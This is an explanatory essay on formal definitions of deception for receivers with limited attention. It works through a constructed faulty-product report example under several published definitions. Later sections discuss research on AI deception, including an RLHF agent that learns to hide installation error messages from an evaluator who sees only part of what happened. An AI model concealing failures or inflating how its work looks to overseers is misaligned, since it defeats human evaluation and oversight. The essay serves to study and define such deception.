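# Deception definitions when the receiver has limited computation, attention or sampling

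## The ideal receiver and a worked example

Game theorists define deception by its effect on a receiver's beliefs. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception as leaving the receiver with incorrect beliefs, which a true statement can also do. Any formal definition of deception therefore needs a model of how the receiver turns messages into beliefs. Much of the literature assumes a receiver who knows how the sender behaves, takes in every message in full and draws the correct conclusion from it.

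Real audiences fall short of this ideal. People skim contracts, miss footnotes, get sums wrong and misjudge the motives of whoever wrote to them. Economists have modelled many of these limits as bounded rationality and limited attention, but that work has developed largely separately from definitions of deception. So it is unclear how far a definition written for the ideal receiver gives sensible results for someone who has time to read only a tenth of the page.

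### Sender, receiver and belief

In a sender-receiver game, the sender (he) learns a fact, called the state, that the receiver (she) does not know. He sends her a message, and she then acts. Her payoff depends on her action and the state. The sender's strategy is the rule for which message he sends in each state. The rule can involve chance. For example, a seller might mention a defect half the time.

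Before the message arrives, the receiver attaches a probability to each state. This is her prior. Her revised probability after the message is her posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

µ(state | message) = P(state) × P(message | state) / P(message)

P(state) is the prior, P(message | state) comes from the sender's strategy, and P(message) is how often the message occurs across all states. The fraction is the share of the message's occurrences that come from the given state. The map µ from messages to posteriors is the receiver's belief function.

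Sobel and many others use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies and a belief function that meet three conditions. The sender's strategy is the best one for him given how the receiver responds. The receiver's action is the best one for her given her beliefs. Her beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply to messages that the sender never sends, because P(message) is then zero. In equilibrium, the receiver is right about how the sender behaves, but she does not have to know the state.

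### Three abilities

*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) explicitly states the usual assumption that the receiver is "aware of the sender's committed policy, and moreover is rational and Bayesian". The receiver therefore needs three abilities, and a person can have any of them without the others.

The ideal receiver knows the sender's strategy. Dughmi and Xu give the example of a prosecutor who claims guilt in every trial. If the judge knows he does this, she learns nothing from the claim and decides on her prior alone; otherwise, the claim may lead her to convict.

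The ideal receiver processes the whole message. This assumption is easy to overlook because most models treat a message as a single symbol, so she cannot skip part of it.

The ideal receiver uses Bayes' rule, logic and arithmetic to compute what a message implies. If a message gives twenty numbers whose sum is the quality of a product, she knows the quality.

An experiment suggests that people's computation fails quickly as problems get harder, even when nothing is hidden from them. Dean (2022), in the lecture slides *Introduction to Bounded Rationality and Limited Information*, reports a study by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which subjects chose, with no time limit, among options whose values were sums spelled out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". With the number of options held at ten, the failure rate rose from 7% when each sum had three operations to 24% when each had seven.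 It reached 65% with forty options of seven operations each. The sample was small (22 subjects, 657 choices), and longer sums also take more reading, so the design does not isolate computation perfectly.

A receiver with all three abilities is an ideal Bayesian receiver. A bounded receiver lacks at least one of them, and a model specifies how. For example, "she reads ten lines at random" determines a posterior, but "she is rather careless" is too vague to do so.

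### Beliefs average back to the prior

The best-known result about ideal receivers comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge sees that choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

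Bayes' rule then gives the judge's beliefs. The investigation points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, so her posterior is 0.5, just enough to convict. In the other 0.4 of cases her posterior is zero and she acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this result.

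The prosecutor cannot move the judge's beliefs in one direction on average. Weighted by how often each arises, her posteriors come to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible, and they prove that this is the only restriction Bayesian rationality imposes, so any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some investigation. The averaging follows from multiplying Bayes' rule by P(message) and summing over all messages. The sender always sends some message, so in any given state the terms P(message | state) add to one, leaving P(state). Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, gives the intuition that a receiver who expects her belief to be higher after the message should raise it before the message comes.

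In this sense no sender fools an ideal receiver on average, but the sense is weak. Three defendants in ten are innocent and go to prison, and the judge is right 70% of the time with the investigation, no more often than by acquitting everyone. A definition of deception that applies to one message in one state, as Sobel's does, can therefore find deception even when the receiver is not fooled on average.

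The derivation also shows that the result depends on the receiver knowing how the sender actually behaves. P(message | state) enters twice, once as the sender's actual behaviour and once as the receiver's belief about it, and the terms cancel only if the two agree. Suppose the judge wrongly believed that the investigation never points to an innocent person. She would hold a belief of 1 after every finding of guilt, and her average posterior would be 0.6, twice the prior. If a receiver reads only a fragment of the message, her beliefs still average to the prior as long as she knows how likely each fragment is in each state, because she can treat the fragment as the message.

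### What silence reveals

The prosecutor could influence the judge only because the law required him to report truthfully. Without some such constraint, a sender who always wants the same action cannot persuade an ideal receiver. Little explains that if one message got a better response, the sender would send it in every state, and it would then carry no information.

The result is different when the receiver can check the facts. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. He may be vague about the contents but may not lie. If he puts no number on the label, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If he writes "at least six", the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six,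 because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

Little works through the same reasoning with numbers. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and sellers disclose it only when it exceeds 1/2. The average quality of silent sellers is then 1/4, so those with quality between 1/4 and 1/2 lose by staying silent, and they disclose too. This lowers the average among the remaining silent sellers to 1/8, and the next group discloses. The process ends only when every seller has disclosed.

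Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the general version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In every sequential equilibrium, which requires the buyer to respond sensibly even to reports she did not expect, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Grossman concludes that a monopolist cannot mislead rational consumers about quality, even with no competitor to expose him and no repeat business to protect.

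Inference from silence requires far more of a receiver than averaging does. She has to know that the seller has the information and wants the sale, notice that something is missing, and follow every step of the argument. Milgrom makes the second requirement explicit by letting his buyer in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". Grossman adds that the facts must cost almost nothing to communicate and verify. His counterexample is a doctor who wants to explain to a patient a contribution to the study of ulcers, which might involve giving the patient four years of medical school.

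Milgrom also takes a step towards a bounded receiver, in a variant of the model where the buyer can assimilate only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts and the salesman may report no more than *k*. Full disclosure is then impossible. In the equilibrium that Milgrom constructs, the salesman reports his *k* most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one she has seen. This scepticism lets her discount what she hears by the right amount despite her limited capacity. The cap on reports excludes the case where a salesman hides a bad fact by sending more than the buyer can read.

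Laboratory subjects are less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers who lacked repeated feedback were not suspicious enough of silence. A companion experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), removed the option of staying silent. Senders had to report a whole number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could have the computer break it into as many as 20 numbers for the receiver to add up. Senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones. In theory, every sender with a number above the lowest should report it plainly, because receivers should treat a complex report, like silence, as a sign of a low number. Yet senders used reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time. Receivers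 guessed too high when the hidden number was low or middling, and they kept doing so in the later rounds, although they learned the true number after each one.

The experiment also gives some evidence that the abilities fail separately. By the researchers' measures, 12.6% of subjects were naive about why senders chose complexity, which is a failure to know the strategy. Another measure found that 33.8% overrated their own arithmetic, and these subjects could understand the senders' motives and still trust a wrong sum. Subjects who were more naive or more overconfident over-guessed by more.

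### A product with one fault

The following example is constructed for comparison and comes from no published paper. Its numbers need only Bayes' rule.

A product is faulty with probability 0.2. A buyer gets 1 from buying a sound product, −3 from buying a faulty one and 0 from not buying. If she believes the probability of a fault is *f*, buying gives her (1 − *f*) − 3*f* = 1 − 4*f* on average, so she buys when *f* is below 0.25. She therefore buys at the prior of 0.2.

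A sound product always comes with a 100-line report. The seller of a faulty product knows about the fault and wants the sale. He can send either a short report, which consists of one line stating the fault, or a long report, which has 100 lines, looks like the report for a sound product and states the fault on one line at a random position. Both reports contain only true statements.

The ideal receiver learns of the fault from either report. The short report states the fault, and she finds the line disclosing it in the long report because she reads to the end, so her belief in a fault is 1 in both cases. If she reads 100 lines and finds no fault, she knows the product is sound, because the report on a faulty one would have contained the line. She buys every sound product and no faulty one, for an average payoff of 0.8. The seller of a faulty product gains nothing by choosing one report over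 the other.

Now take a buyer who reads ten lines at random and stops. The number is fixed; receivers who choose how much to read, at a cost, need a richer model. In every other respect she is ideal. She knows what sellers of faulty products do, she knows that she has skipped ninety lines, and she applies Bayes' rule without error. Suppose that sellers of faulty products always send the long report. Her ten lines miss the fault with probability 0.9, so a faulty product and a clean reading occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A sound product, which always gives a clean reading, has probability 0.8. After ten clean lines her belief in a fault is

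µ(faulty | ten clean lines) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.98 = 0.184

This is below 0.25, and she buys.

| Case | Probability | Ideal receiver: belief in a fault, action | Ten-line receiver: belief in a fault, action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound product | 0.80 | 0, buys | 0.184, buys |
| Faulty, fault outside the ten lines | 0.18 | 1, does not buy | 0.184, buys |
| Faulty, fault within the ten lines | 0.02 | 1, does not buy | 1, does not buy |

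Sellers of faulty products have good reason to use the long report, as she expects, because they sell to her nine times in ten with it and never with the short one. If some of them did use the short report, ten clean lines would be more reassuring. With half of them doing so, her belief in a fault after reading those lines would fall to 0.09/0.89, or about 0.10. Ten clean lines can therefore leave her with a belief in a fault of at most 0.184, and she buys regardless of how many of these sellers use each report.

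The example assumes that sound products also come with 100-line reports, so buyers can't infer a fault from length alone. If sellers of sound products could write "no fault" on one verifiable line and always did, buyers could infer the fault from a 100-line report without reading it, much as receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues should have inferred bad news from a complex report. Grossman's buyer draws conclusions from a seller's silence, but the ten-line receiver can't, because she doesn't know whether the seller left the information out or put it in the ninety lines she skipped.

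Her average payoff is 0.8 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.26, compared with 0.2 if she bought without reading anything and 0.8 if she read everything. Her beliefs still average to the prior, since 0.98 × 0.184 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.2. She reasons correctly and is not mistaken about the seller, yet she buys nine out of every ten faulty products that come with a long report.

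## Game-theoretic definitions and where the receiver enters them

Whether the long report deceives the ten-line buyer depends on the definition of deception, especially its benchmark, which is the belief or payoff used for comparison. The benchmark may be what another message would have produced, what she believed beforehand, or what a different strategy would have produced.

The definitions below come from published papers, none of which discusses the long report. The verdicts on the report are new, calculated by putting the example's numbers into the published formulas. They apply to a seller of a faulty product who sends the long report. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations assume that every seller of a faulty product sends it.

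### Another message as the benchmark

Sobel compares the belief that a message produces with the belief that some other available message would have produced. A message m is deceptive in the true state θ if the sender could have sent a message n such that

µ(· | m) = p × µ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

The dot stands for all the states, so µ(· | m) is the receiver's full set of probabilities after m. The weight p is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability, and the belief after n must give the true state some probability. The belief after m is therefore a mixture of the belief after n and ρ.

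The receiver enters Sobel's definition only through µ, which assigns a belief to each message. Sobel states separately what makes µ rational, and a message can be deceptive whether or not µ is rational. He applies the definition to several receivers from behavioural economics, including one who takes statements literally and one who cannot tell a sender's first-period actions from his second-period ones. The definition works with any model of the receiver that supplies µ.

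The ideal receiver assigns probability 1 to a fault after either report. The equation would need p = 1, which is outside the permitted range, so the long report is not deceptive. Now suppose the ten-line receiver misses the fault. She assigns it probability 0.184 after the long report but would have assigned it probability 1 after the short one. The equation holds with p = 0.184 and with ρ as certainty that the product is sound, so the long report is deceptive for her under the same definition.

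This verdict requires that the seller could have sent the short report. Suppose a regulation forced all sellers to write 100 lines and put any fault at a random position. The buyer would read, believe and do exactly what she does now, but the report would not be deceptive, because the seller would have nothing clearer to send. Sobel regards this as a merit. He proves that a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deception, and he considers that property essential to any definition of deception.

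Sobel also defines strong deception, in which the belief after n lies on the straight line between the belief after m and certainty of the truth. The two definitions coincide with two states but can differ with three. Suppose a product may be sound, have a bad motor or have a bad battery, and the motor is in fact bad. Message m leaves all three equally probable, while n rules out a sound product and leaves motor and battery at one half each. Message m is deceptive because the belief after it mixes the belief after n with some probability on "sound". It is not strongly deceptive, because moving in a straight line from equal probabilities towards certainty of a bad motor would make a bad battery less probable, and n makes it more probable.

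The difference disappears when the sender could send a message that would make the receiver certain of the truth. Any message that leaves her in even slight doubt is then strongly deceptive. By this standard, the long report is deceptive even towards a buyer who reads 99 of its lines at random and has only a 1% chance of missing the fault.

### Realised and average beliefs

The long report does not lead the ten-line receiver to a single belief. It leaves her at 0.184 nine times in ten and at 1 the tenth time. Sobel's basic model has no room for this, since the receiver observes the message exactly, but he sketches an extension in which she observes a random function of it. The sender then works with the average of the beliefs that each observation would produce, weighted by how likely the message makes it:

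0.9 × 0.184 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.265

The realised belief is what one buyer ends up believing, while the average is what the seller can expect when he sends the report, since he does not know which lines she will read. Both are below 1, so compared with the short report, the long one is deceptive by either measure, except towards a buyer who happens to find the fault.

The average belief in a fault, 0.265, can mislead because no buyer ever holds it. A buyer who did would refuse to buy, since 0.265 is above the threshold of 0.25. The actual buyer refuses only one time in ten.

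### Damage

Sobel separates deception, which concerns beliefs, from damage, which concerns payoffs. A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an action that is better for her in the true state. The ideal receiver gets 0 after either report. The ten-line receiver gets 0 after the short report and 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 on average after the long one, so the long report damages her. The average has to be taken over her actions, because working out one action from the average belief of 0.265 would wrongly show no harm.

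A message can also deceive the buyer without harming her. If the prior probability of a fault is raised to 0.3, her probability of a fault after reading ten clean lines is 0.27/0.97 = 0.278. She does not buy, and she would not have bought after the short report either, but the long report leaves her belief much further from the truth than the short one would have.

Sobel's (2023) lecture slides, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, turned this separation into a general scheme. He matches each way of ranking beliefs by their distance from the truth with a class of receivers. One belief is more deceptive than another exactly when it is at least as bad for every receiver in the class and worse for some. Strong deception corresponds to the class of all receivers, whatever their preferences. His earlier, weaker definition corresponds to receivers who have one correct action for each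 state, such as buyers choosing which product to buy. For buyers deciding whether to buy at all, a message about a bad product is deceptive if another message would have made the product seem less likely to be worth buying.

The last definition fits the example, because the long report leaves the ten-line receiver with a probability of 0.816 that the product is worth buying, and the short report would have left her with zero. Under the scheme, a report can also deceive the buyer with the prior of 0.3 without harming her, because another buyer with the same beliefs and less to lose would have bought.

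With two states, most of these rankings reduce to the probability of the true state. One exception is what Sobel calls zenith deception, which occurs only if the true state is not the most probable one after the message but would have been after a different message. Whether a report meets this definition can depend on whether we use the receiver's realised belief or her average belief. For example, a buyer with the original prior of 0.2 reads fifty lines. If all fifty are clean, her belief in a fault falls to 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the long report is zenith-deceptive when she misses the fault. Her average belief is 0.56, which makes a fault the more probable state, so the report is not zenith-deceptive on average.

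The slides also discuss US Federal Trade Commission cases. In one, Kellogg's had advertised that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The commission considered this misleading because half of the children in the study showed no increase. Sobel lists a complete description of the evidence among the messages Kellogg's could have sent instead, but that may be too long for a receiver who reads only ten lines.

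### The information a signal carries

Philosophers who study signalling want a definition that also covers animals and bacteria, to which it is hard to attribute beliefs. The best-known one is Brian Skyrms's from 2010, which Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A sender deceives when it systematically sends misleading signals and gains from them at the receiver's expense. To measure gain and expense, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the state.

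The probabilities in this account come from the prior and the sender's strategy. They describe how signals correlate with states, regardless of how any particular receiver interprets the signals. The receiver enters the account only through the payoffs, because her response determines who gains and who loses.

Only faulty products generate a 100-line report with a fault on one of its lines, so the long report raises the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 1, as the short report does. Skyrms measures information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new probabilities with the old and gives log₂(1/0.2) = 2.3 bits for each report. A receiver who reads only ten lines loses from the long report and the seller gains, but the signal is not misleading, so it counts as not deceptive however few lines the receiver reads.

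The verdict changes only if the lines the buyer reads count as the signal instead of the report. Ten clean lines carry about 0.001 bits and lower the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.184. The seller makes a sale he would otherwise have lost, the buyer loses 3, and sellers do this systematically, so all of Skyrms's conditions hold. However, this substantially revises the account, because the seller chooses the report, while the ten lines are drawn at random. Averaging over the possible draws gives a probability of 0.265, which is above 0.2, so the signal is again not misleading.

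Fallis and Lewis think that Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. In their example, a ball is under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probability for each remaining cup rises from one third to one half. One of those cups is empty, and raising its probability makes the evidence misleading by Skyrms's test, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. With two states the two tests agree, so the verdicts on the long report do not change.

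They also drop the condition that the receiver must lose, since people tell white lies to benefit those they deceive. They keep the condition that the sender gains, but also require the gain to explain why senders keep using the signal, which excludes accidental deception. The long report meets this condition because the sender can use it to sell faulty products that would not sell with the short report.

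Fallis and Lewis assume that the receiver responds optimally to the sender's strategy. They call this assumption inessential, but make it so that their examples of deception do not depend on an ignorant or irrational receiver. In one example, the females of an imaginary species are land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic with equal probability. Land-dwelling females send a certain signal 7/9 of the time, and amphibious females send it 2/9 of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9, although he knows exactly how females behave. Both kinds of female get the mating place they prefer, and neither has a reason to change. Deception therefore does not require a bounded receiver, even on a definition that uses the prior as its benchmark.

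### Misuse that the receiver expects

The ten-line buyer knows that sellers of faulty products use long reports to hide the faults. Philosophers disagree about whether a signal can deceive a receiver that already allows for its misuse, and their standard example is a firefly. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. Skyrms considers this an obvious case of deception.

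Fallis and Lewis accept that the mimicry looks like deception but deny that it is. Once the males' behaviour has adapted to the mimicry, the signal raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion. It only rules out the possibility that neither is nearby, much as turning over an empty cup rules out one place for the ball. The signal did mislead males when the mimicry began, because it then mainly indicated a mate. Fallis and Lewis note that the later signal would still count as deceptive if merely preventing someone from becoming better informed were deception, but they say most philosophers would call that keeping someone in the dark.

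Under Sobel's definition, the firefly's signal is deceptive if she could have sent one that revealed what she was, even though the male expects some mimicry. The long report differs slightly from the mating signal because ten clean lines move the buyer's belief away from the truth even when she expects the long report, though only by 1.6 percentage points. The wrong done to her is tiny if it is the false reassurance, but large if it is the failure to tell her what a short report would have told her.

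Two other accounts deal with expected misuse directly. Peter Godfrey-Smith treats a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the signalling system by becoming more common. Fallis and Lewis make this precise by asking whether the receiver's best response would change if the sender were more likely to use the signal in a given state. If the prior probability of a faulty product is 0.2, the ten-line buyer still buys after ten clean lines even when every seller of a faulty product uses the long report, so its use is not deceptive. If the prior is 0.3 and half of these sellers use the long report, she puts the probability of a faulty product at 0.16 after ten clean lines and buys. If all of them use it, that probability rises to 0.278 and she stops buying. The long report is therefore deceptive when half of these sellers use it, because wider use would change her best response.

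Gregory McWhirter's account of deception depends on how one sender differs from the average. The receiver knows how senders behave on average but not how this one behaves, and a sender misuses a signal if it makes her underestimate the true state and overestimate a false one. Suppose again that the prior probability of a fault is 0.2, that half of the sellers of faulty products use the short report, and that one seller always uses the long one. After ten clean lines, the buyer's estimate is 0.10, which is correct for an average seller but too low for this one, whose correct figure is 0.184, so he misuses the report. If every seller did the same, none would differ from the average and there would be no misuse, even though buyers would end up with more faulty products than before.

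Fallis and Lewis reject both accounts. Their counterexample to Godfrey-Smith is the amphibious females, who could send the land-dwellers' signal every time without giving the male a reason to respond differently. Like the male, the ten-line buyer at a prior of 0.2 has no reason to change her response. She keeps buying because she loses too little from the misuse to stop, so her buying is weak evidence that nobody is deceiving her.

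### Regret against the prior

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception for use in training and testing AI systems that talk to people. Their definition compares the listener's payoff with what she would have got by ignoring the speaker:

regret = payoff from acting on the prior − payoff from acting after the message

Both payoffs are calculated in the true state. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, neutral if it is zero, and altruistic if it is negative. The receiver enters the definition twice, through her rule for updating beliefs and through the action she then chooses. Her model of the speaker does not have to be correct.

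The formula above follows the text of their abstract. The abstract's equation reverses the two payoffs, which would make a speaker deceptive when he helps. The text fits the usual meaning of regret, and *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) appears to describe the same definition in terms of the regret a listener incurs by listening.

At a prior of 0.2, the receiver would have bought without reading anything, for a payoff of −3 when the product is faulty. The ideal receiver gets 0 after the long report, so her regret is −3. The ten-line receiver finds the fault one time in ten, so she gets −2.7 on average and her regret is −0.3. Because both regrets are negative, this definition classes a seller who hides the fault in a hundred lines as altruistic towards both receivers.

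When the prior probability of a fault is 0.3, a buyer who reads nothing does not buy, so the benchmark payoff is 0. If she reads fifty lines, she misses an existing fault half the time. When she finds no fault, her probability that there is one falls to 0.15/0.85 = 0.18, and she buys. Her average payoff in the faulty state is −1.5. Her regret relative to the benchmark is 1.5, so the report is deceptive for her, though it is neutral for the ideal receiver.

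Reading more can therefore turn a neutral report into a deceptive one. With a prior of 0.3, a buyer who reads up to 22 lines never buys, so her regret is zero. At 23 lines, a clean reading is just enough to make her buy, and her average payoff is −2.31 if the product is faulty. Her regret then falls as she reads more, reaching zero when she reads all 100 lines. A buyer who reads fifty lines still gains overall, because reading lets her buy sound products. Her average payoff across all products is 0.7 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.25, compared with 0 if she reads nothing. Regret in the faulty state does not include this gain.

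The listener's payoff in the formula can also represent the accuracy of her beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues compared both versions with human judgement. Fifty people rated the deceptiveness of ten exchanges in each of three situations on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings. The table shows how closely their ratings correlated with each measure and with the ratings of GPT-4, which did best of three language models.

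| Situation | Regret in payoff | Regret in belief | Both combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed beliefs more closely than payoffs in all three situations, which gives some support to Sobel's decision to keep damage out of the definition. The advantage of the combined measure is harder to interpret because it comes from a regression, and a regression cannot do worse than its parts on the ratings it was fitted to. The abstract does not mention testing it on separate ratings.

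In a follow-up, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) restate the earlier regret as the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, whatever its direction. By that measure the ideal receiver, who moves from 0.2 to the truth, scores 0.8, and the ten-line receiver who misses the fault scores 0.016. They acknowledge that this does not separate learning from being misled, and they propose belief misalignment instead. This is the distance of the listener's beliefs from the truth after the conversation minus the distance before it, divided by the number of the speaker's utterances. For a single report, the ideal receiver scores −0.8. The ten-line receiver scores +0.016 when she misses the fault, so the report counts as slightly deceptive. If the formula uses her average belief, she scores −0.065 and the report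 does not count as deceptive.

Twenty annotators rated sixty dialogues between language models in this second study. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the unsigned change in belief, and 0.61 with a count of false statements. With so few dialogues, the gap between the first two is too small to show which measure is better. The listener was also very different from the ten-line receiver. Another language model estimated her beliefs from the whole conversation, and in the paper's formal model she is close to credulous, since she takes each stated fact to be true with a fixed high probability.

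### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a receiver who grades the sender. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare samples of an AI system's behaviour, and training favours the behaviour they prefer. If they see only part of what the system did, training favours what looks good to them. In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. The log is empty whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely gives the empty log a good grade, so the agent learns to hide errors.

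The receiver enters through a belief function, B, which gives the probability she assigns to each course of events, given what she observes. It can be any probability distribution, Bayesian or not. B determines the value she expects each course of events to have, averaged over what she might observe. Her overestimation error is the amount by which this expected value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. A policy, which is a sender's strategy extended over time, shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it raises both the average overestimation error and the average value she expects.

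In the example, suppose the buyer grades sellers by the value she expects their products to have, where a sound product is worth 1 and a faulty one −3. The reference policy is to disclose faults in the short report. An ideal receiver always knows the true value, so her overestimation error is zero under either policy. The ten-line receiver expects a value of 1 − 4 × 0.184 = 0.27 after ten clean lines. For a faulty product with a long report, she expects −0.06 on average, an overestimate of 2.94. Across all products, the average overestimate is 0.59. She never overestimates under the reference policy, so the long report meets the first condition.

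The second condition depends on whether her beliefs adjust to the seller's policy. If she reads ten clean lines the same way under both policies, the average value she perceives is 0.20 when sellers of faulty products use long reports and −0.39 when they use short ones, so the long report is deceptive inflation. But if she knows which policy the sellers follow, she knows that ten clean lines mean a sound product under the reference policy. The average value she perceives is then 0.20 under both policies, and there is no deceptive inflation.

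This follows from the averaging result for Bayesian receivers. The true average value is 0.20 whatever the reports look like, because reports do not change the products. A receiver who knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule is right about this average. Lang and colleagues make this point for an evaluator who reasons ideally and knows the exact policy, a case they call unrealistic. The ten-line buyer meets both conditions while reading only a tenth of the page. Under this definition, the verdict therefore changes if the receiver's belief function stays the same when the policy changes, but not merely because the receiver reads less.

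The paper's central theorem concerns a policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not actually best. Compared with a truly best policy that does not look best to her, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value so that the evaluator does not underrate it. The theorem assumes that events fully determine what the evaluator observes, so it does not cover a reader who picks lines at random. The paper's example of overjustification also depends on how much the evaluator reads. The agent prints an overly long log to prove that an installation succeeded, and the evaluator reads all of it and merely dislikes the length. The same log could hide a failure from someone who stops after ten lines.

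### How the benchmark changes the verdict

The table gives the verdicts on the long report at a prior of 0.2. "Fault missed" means the ten lines she read did not include the fault, and "average" means the average over all the lines she might have read. Lang and colleagues define deception for whole policies, so only the average applies to their definition.

| Definition | Benchmark | Ideal receiver | Ten-line receiver, fault missed | Ten-line receiver, average |
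|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel, deception | Short report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sobel, damage | Short report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skyrms, with the report as the signal | Prior | No | No | No |
| Skyrms, with the lines she reads as the signal | Prior | No | Yes | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, regret in payoff | Acting on the prior | No | No | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief misalignment | Prior | No | Yes | No |
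| Lang and colleagues, same beliefs under both policies | Short-report policy | No | – | Yes |
| Lang and colleagues, beliefs follow the policy | Short-report policy | No | – | No |

The "no" entries for average beliefs against the prior are not an accident of the numbers. Take any receiver who knows the sender's strategy and applies Bayes' rule to whatever part of the message she reads. By Bayes' rule, P(reading | θ) = P(reading) × µ(θ | reading) / P(θ). Her average belief in the true state, given that state, is therefore

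Σ P(reading | θ) × µ(θ | reading) = Σ P(reading) × µ(θ | reading)² / P(θ)

The sum on the right is the average of her squared beliefs. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, and her average belief over all states is the prior, P(θ). The whole expression is therefore at least P(θ)² / P(θ) = P(θ). So a sender's strategy cannot, on average, lower her belief in the true state below her prior, however little she reads.

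This protection applies to the strategy as a whole, but not to each message in it. If half of the sellers of faulty products use the short report, the average belief in a fault after a long report on a faulty product falls to 0.9 × 0.101 + 0.1 = 0.191. That is below the prior, so the long report is now deceptive on average as well. This happens whenever fewer than five in nine of these sellers use the long report. The protection also does not extend to payoffs, as in the case of the fifty-line reader with a prior of 0.3.

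Sobel considers using the receiver's prior as the benchmark and gives two reasons against it. Under it, a message could be deceptive even though the receiver's beliefs do not depend on what the sender says, and outside equilibrium a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. He also notes that partial disclosure usually improves on the prior, so it would not count as deceptive even when the sender could have disclosed everything. The prior is a low standard for the seller of the faulty product, because the buyer was going to buy anyway.

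A definition can also compare the receiver with a more capable one. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) does this for agents who reason to a limited depth about others' thinking. It measures a victim's regret against the decision of an agent who reasons deeply enough to detect the deception. The same measure can be applied to reading, with the ideal receiver as the benchmark. The ten-line buyer gets −2.7 on average from a faulty product with a long report and the ideal receiver gets 0, so regret is 2.7. Regret would still be 2.7 under the regulation that forced every seller to write 100 lines, even though the seller would then have no clearer message to send.

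## The causal definition with a bounded receiver

Sobel's definition applies both to a seller who writes 100 lines out of habit and to one who hopes the buyer will miss the fault. A definition developed for AI systems separates them by requiring the sender to intend an effect on the receiver. It defines beliefs and intentions by how agents would behave in different circumstances, so applying it doesn't require looking inside them. Ward first proposed this definition with other colleagues, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it briefly and turns it into an algorithm.

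### Structural causal games

The definition uses structural causal games, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced to combine causal models with game theory. Such a game is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables belong to agents, and utility variables give the agents' payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow shows a causal influence. An agent's policy gives its decision for each thing it might know, so the sender's strategy is its policy.

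All the randomness in the game comes from background variables, and a setting is one draw of all of them. A setting and a policy for each agent together determine every variable in the game. We can therefore rerun a setting with one change, such as giving the same reader a different report on the same product.

### The war game

In Sahbane and colleagues' version, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The sender deceives the receiver about the proposition if:

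- the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
- the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the sender does not believe it.

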